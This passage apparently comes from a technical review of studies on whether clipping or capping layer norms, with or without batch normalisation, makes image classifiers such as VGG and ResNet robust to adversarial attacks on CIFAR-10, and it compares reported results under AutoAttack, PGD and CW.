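Liang and Huang ran the broadest test of norm control on ordinary networks. They trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs: VGG-11, a plain chain of layers; ResNet-18; SENet-18, a residual network that also learns to reweight its channels; and RegNetX-200MF, a small network from a later residual family. They controlled the norms with weight decay, with Sedghi and colleagues' method for clipping singular values, or with norm decay, a penalty Liang and Huang devised.

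Every network trained in these ways had practically zero robust accuracy against attacks that changed each number by up to 4/255 or 8/255. Liang and Huang therefore reduced the attack size to 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit image can represent. The table gives the percentage robust accuracy under AutoAttack at this size for each clipping threshold.

| Network | No clipping | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
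|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 56.7 | 54.1 | 52.2 | 48.8 | 55.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 41.7 | 35.2 | 44.1 |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 37.4 | 35.2 | 35.6 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8 | 28.8 | 29.0 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 28.5 |

Under attack, ResNet-18's accuracy rose by up to 7.1 percentage points, VGG-11's fell by up to 11.4, and RegNet's fell by at least 5.8 at every threshold. On unaltered images, VGG-11's accuracy also fell at every threshold, from 90.4% to 87.6% at a threshold of 0.5. RegNet's accuracy on these images rose from 91.8% to 93.9% at the same threshold, even though its accuracy under attack fell.

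Liang and Huang report one figure per setting, so it is hard to tell how much of this is chance. The networks with the weakest penalties give a rough idea, since a penalty of 0.00001 should hardly affect training. The results for these and the unpenalised networks range from 60.1% to 60.3% for VGG-11, from 37.0% to 40.9% for ResNet-18 and from 30.6% to 34.8% for RegNet. VGG-11's loss is far outside its range. ResNet-18's gain is only a few points outside its range, and RegNet's loss shrinks to between 1.6 and 2.9 points if measured from the lowest of its nearly unpenalised networks.

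Norm decay provides a test of whether these results come from the mismatch between Euclidean distance and the change to each number. One version penalises each layer's norm for the maximum-norm distance. This norm limits how much a layer can enlarge the largest change to any single number, so it suits the attack better than the spectral norm does. If the mismatch were the main problem, this penalty should protect the network better than clipping does.

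This penalty didn't protect ordinary networks from attack. At a strength of 0.01, it lowered robust accuracy from 37.0% to 20.0% for ResNet-18, from 34.8% to 23.2% for RegNet, and by 7.1 points for SENet-18 and 3.3 points for VGG-11. Accuracy on unaltered images either hardly changed or rose. At a strength of 0.0001, the penalty raised ResNet-18's robust accuracy to 38.9%, which is within the range of the nearly unpenalised networks. Strong weight decay did similar damage, lowering ResNet-18's robust accuracy to 28.2% at a strength of 0.01.

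Liang and Huang suggest that a network with constrained norms may have to become more sensitive near the images to stay accurate, because training rewards only accuracy. They did not measure local sensitivity, so this is a conjecture. Batch normalisation is another possible explanation, since it can restore the scale that a penalty removes from the convolutions.

They tested this second explanation by also limiting the norm of every batch normalisation layer to 5. Robustness stayed about as low as before. But this limit is loose. ResNet-18 has 17 convolutions in sequence, and if a normalisation with norm 5 follows each one, the normalisations alone allow stretching by a factor of up to $5^{17}$, or about 760 billion. The experiment therefore shows that a loose limit doesn't help, but not whether a tight one would.

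### A wide residual network

Senderovich and colleagues also used AutoAttack, on the wide residual network with 17 million weights described earlier. The table gives their results for uncompressed layers, in per cent. "Division" is the method of Gouk and colleagues, which also limits batch normalisation.

| Control | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
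| None | 95.52 | 54.22 | 77.97 | 27.24 |
| Clipping at 2 | 95.99 | 55.77 | 79.92 | 28.15 |
| Clipping at 1 | 95.27 | 53.27 | 78.99 | 27.84 |
| Division | 95.17 | 53.39 | 78.59 | 26.85 |

On CIFAR-10, division lowered clean accuracy by 0.35 points and robust accuracy by 0.83 points, and it raised accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions, such as blur and noise, by only 0.03 points. The paper gives a more favourable account, stating that division by itself already increases accuracy and the robustness measures "substantially".

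Senderovich and colleagues trained the network uncompressed and at three levels of compression, which provides a check on the small gain from clipping at 2. Without any control of the singular values, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied between 52.3% and 55.1% across these four versions, so a single difference of 1.5 points is weak evidence. But clipping at 2 improved robust accuracy in all four versions on both datasets, by an average of 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 points on CIFAR-100. Clipping at 1 lowered the CIFAR-10 average by 1.3 points, and division lowered it by 0.3.

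Part of the gain from clipping at 2 comes from better accuracy on unaltered images, because only images that the network already classifies correctly can withstand an attack. Among the images that the uncompressed network classified correctly, clipping barely raised the share that withstood the attack on CIFAR-100, from 34.9% to 35.2%, and raised it slightly on CIFAR-10, from 56.8% to 58.1%.

### Two conflicting results for VGG

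Senderovich and colleagues saw a larger effect in VGG-19, where all the robustness measures improved on both datasets. Clipping nearly always worked better than division. They clipped at 0.5, the same threshold at which Liang and Huang's VGG-11 lost 11.4 points.

The attacks may have differed in size. Liang and Huang used 1/255 per number, but Senderovich and colleagues do not state theirs. Their five-layer LipConvNet, a chain of skew-orthogonal convolutions, had a certified accuracy of 59.1% at a Euclidean radius of 0.14 but a robust accuracy of only 31.1% under AutoAttack. If the certificates are valid, no attack within that radius could have pushed accuracy below 59.1%, so the perturbations must have been longer. The ordinary wide network kept 54% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would be surprising at 4/255 or more, where Liang and Huang's networks had almost no accuracy left. An ordinary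 network also should not be so much more robust than a 1-Lipschitz one, so the two networks may have faced attacks of different sizes.

Batch normalisation could matter too. Liang and Huang apparently used it in VGG-11, since they also report results for that network with limits on its normalisation layers. Gouk and colleagues trained VGG-19 with and without it, and Senderovich and colleagues don't say which version they used. If they used the version without it, clipping would have reduced the whole network's sensitivity, whereas in VGG-11 the normalisation could have restored that sensitivity.

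The training also differed. Liang and Huang compared clipping with a VGG-11 trained without weight decay, at an initial learning rate of 0.01. Senderovich and colleagues trained their wide network on a schedule from Gouk and colleagues, which starts at a learning rate of 0.1 and runs for 200 epochs. Clipping raises the effective learning rate of convolutions followed by normalisation, so the same threshold can have different effects under different schedules.

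None of these differences explains why VGG-11 was far more robust than the other three networks before clipping, at 60% compared with 35% to 37%, and then lost the most. Settling the conflict would require training both networks with and without normalisation and testing them against attacks of the same size.

### Removing batch normalisation

Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues tested whether batch normalisation hides the effect of clipping. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five methods meant to give every convolution and fully connected layer a norm of 1, then repeated the training without batch normalisation. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in 50 small steps to raise the loss while staying within a fixed distance of the original, and with an attack by Carlini and Wagner (CW). All figures are percentages.

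| Control | Clean | PGD | CW | Clean, no normalisation | PGD, no normalisation | CW, no normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 22.2 | 13.9 | – | – | – |
| Division by the reshaped kernel's norm | 94.8 | 23.5 | 16.7 | 88.8 | 35.2 | 48.5 |
| Division by the convolution's norm | 90.0 | 16.1 | 18.8 | 19.8 | 14.7 | 12.6 |
| Clipping through the Fourier transform | 94.2 | 21.7 | 20.5 | 68.3 | 39.8 | 43.8 |
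| Control by Gram iteration | 93.2 | 21.1 | 24.1 | 39.4 | 16.2 | 11.9 |
| FastClip | 95.3 | 24.5 | 24.3 | 92.1 | 41.4 | 56.3 |

With batch normalisation, FastClip raised accuracy under PGD by only 2.3 points, and three of the other methods lowered it. Without batch normalisation, FastClip reached 41.4% accuracy under PGD and lost about three points of clean accuracy. The other methods trained less well without it, and three of them fell below 70% clean accuracy. On MNIST, the unclipped network had 15.3% accuracy under PGD, while FastClip had 47.9% with batch normalisation and 78.5% without it.

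These results fit the idea that control has to cover the whole network, but there are no figures for a network with neither clipping nor batch normalisation. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues cite earlier work in which batch normalisation made networks easier to attack, so removing it may have improved robustness even without clipping.

The attacks also make the CIFAR-10 figures hard to compare with others. The stated attack size is 0.02, which equals about 5/255 if it is the largest change to any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. But the uncontrolled ResNet-18 still classified 22% of the images correctly under PGD, whereas Liang and Huang's networks classified almost none correctly under AutoAttack at the smaller size of 4/255. Either the PGD attack was much weaker than AutoAttack or the 0.02 refers to another scale or distance measure.

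The CW attack has a further problem. In its usual form, it has no fixed size. It looks for the perturbation that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max(\text{margin at } x+\delta,\ 0),$$

and 0.02 is then the value of $c$. The result depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose that an image has a margin of 1, which falls by 10 per unit of distance, so the prediction changes at a distance of 0.1. With $c = 0.02$, the sum is smallest exactly at that distance, and the attack just succeeds. Now halve all the scores. The prediction still changes at 0.1, but the margin falls at only half the rate, so the sum is smallest at 0.05 and the attack stops halfway.

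Clipping every layer to norm 1 without batch normalisation keeps the scores small, which can make the CW attack fail without making the network more robust. The table is consistent with this, since CW was stronger than PGD on the uncontrolled network but weaker on the FastClip network without batch normalisation. The PGD figures are more reliable because the size of that attack doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

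A compromise is to keep batch normalisation and apply FastClip to each convolution and its normalisation together. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues report that this improved robustness and reduced clean accuracy less than removing the normalisation did. Limiting the normalisation layers separately, as Gouk and colleagues do, made training harder and did not significantly improve robustness.

### What adversarial training does differently

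By 2020, the best adversarial training methods that Liang and Huang cite had reached 59.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of size 8/255. Liang and Huang's norm-controlled networks kept almost no accuracy at that size. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reported about 74% under AutoAttack at the same size, a record at the time.

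A linear classifier shows how adversarial training controls sensitivity. Let the score be $w^\top x$, positive for one class and negative for the other. If each pixel value can change by at most $\epsilon$, the worst perturbation lowers every margin by exactly $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. Training on these worst-case images is therefore equivalent to training on the original images with $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ subtracted from each margin. The classifier can reduce this loss by relying on fewer pixels, which lowers $\|w\|_1$ even if the Euclidean length of $w$ stays the same.

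In a deep network, the gradient at each training image plays the role of $w$. Near an image, the network acts approximately like a single matrix that maps small changes in the image to changes in the scores. In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2020) proved that a form of adversarial training is equivalent to penalising the norm of this matrix at the training images. They also found that adversarial training reduces the matrix's singular values.

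The layers can keep large norms while this happens, because successive layers don't have to stretch the same directions. Liang and Huang's earlier finding that adversarially trained networks have equal or larger layer norms comes from comparing all four architectures under three versions of adversarial training. Some norms were much larger in RegNet and SENet-18.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, for two reasons. First, it used the norms for the maximum-norm distance, which can be up to 256 times larger or smaller than the spectral norm for the layer with 65,536 inputs and outputs from the first section. Second, batch normalisation makes the loss independent of a kernel's scale. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the weights, and each step of ordinary gradient descent increases their Euclidean norm. Liang and Huang used an initial learning rate of 0.1 for adversarial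 training, compared with 0.01 in their clipping experiments. If the ordinary networks in the comparison trained at the lower rate, the difference in rates could account for part of the difference in norms. The comparison still shows that a robust network can have large layer norms.

### Adding a cap to adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks overfit badly. They can withstand attacks on nearly all training images but only about half the test images. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, therefore capped spectral norms to reduce this generalisation gap, rather than to replace adversarial training.

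They first extended the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues to attacked images. For a single-step Euclidean attack of size $\epsilon$ on a network with $K$ layers, the product of norms $P$ in the bound becomes

$$P\left(1 + \frac{\epsilon}{\kappa}\,P\sum_{i=1}^{K}\prod_{j=1}^{i}\|W_j\|_2\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is a lower limit on the length of the loss gradient at any input the attack can reach. The extra term arises because the attack depends on the network, so a small change to the weights also changes the perturbation. With ten layers of norm 1, the term is $10\,\epsilon/\kappa$. If every norm is 2, it is about 2.1 million times $\epsilon/\kappa$, and $P$ multiplies the whole bracket by another 1,024. The bound thus gives a stronger reason to keep norms small under attack than without one. It assumes smooth activations, which excludes the ReLU, and it inherits the looseness of the original.

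In their experiments, Farnia and colleagues used the same capping rule as Gouk and colleagues and estimated each norm by power iteration on the convolution itself. They chose the cap from among four to six candidate values using 500 validation images. The table gives the percentage accuracy on attacked images for networks trained against the 15-step PGD attack.

| Data and network | Attack limited by | Training, no cap | Test, no cap | Training, cap | Test, cap |
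|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Euclidean distance | 99 | 50 | 92 | 62 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Change per number | 99 | 44 | 86 | 54 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception | Euclidean distance | 99 | 53 | 100 | 58 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Euclidean distance | 99 | 49 | 100 | 55 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Change per number | 98 | 44 | 72 | 53 |
| SVHN, AlexNet | Euclidean distance | 100 | 78 | 85 | 81 |

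Capping the singular values raised test accuracy under attack in 27 of the 32 combinations of data, network and adversarial training method, and left it unchanged to the nearest percentage point in the other five. The benefit was more consistent than in any of the experiments without adversarial training. The cap helped about as much against attacks that limit the change to each input value as against those that limit the Euclidean size of the whole change. It also made AlexNet more robust without adversarial training, but adversarial training alone helped more, and the two together helped most. When AlexNet was trained without attacks, the cap left its accuracy on unaltered images at 79%.

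The results may be better partly because these networks had no batch normalisation, which could have undone the cap. They also had no weight decay or dropout, so the baseline is weak. For AlexNet under the Euclidean PGD attack, validation accuracy was 48% without any of these methods, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalisation, 55% with weight decay and 60% with the cap. Farnia and colleagues chose the best of several caps but report only one strength each for dropout and weight decay, so tuning may explain some of the cap's five-point lead over weight decay. With only 500 validation images, each figure has a standard error of about two points from sampling alone.

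The same AlexNet provides one of the few direct comparisons between controlling the convolution and controlling the reshaped kernel. With a cap of 1.6 on the convolutions, both convolutions had a final norm of 1.60, and validation accuracy was 60%. With the same cap on the reshaped kernels, the convolutions had norms of 7.72 and 7.45, the network fitted the attacked training images perfectly, and validation accuracy was 55%. A lower cap on the reshaped kernels might have closed this gap, since a cap of about 0.33 would have reduced the convolutions' norms to about 1.6.

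The Euclidean attacks were 5% as long as the average image, or about 2.44 for CIFAR-10. That implies an average image length of 48.8, which is too close to the 55.4 of a completely white image for the pixels to be on a scale from 0 to 1, so 2.44 can't be compared with the 1.74 for an attack at 8/255. Farnia and colleagues also tested these networks with the same attacks they used in training, two years before AutoAttack appeared, so a stronger attack might lower both the baselines and the gains.

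The cap added little to the time adversarial training took. Forty epochs of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 took 229 seconds with ordinary training, 2,917 seconds with Euclidean PGD training and 3,077 seconds with PGD training and the cap.
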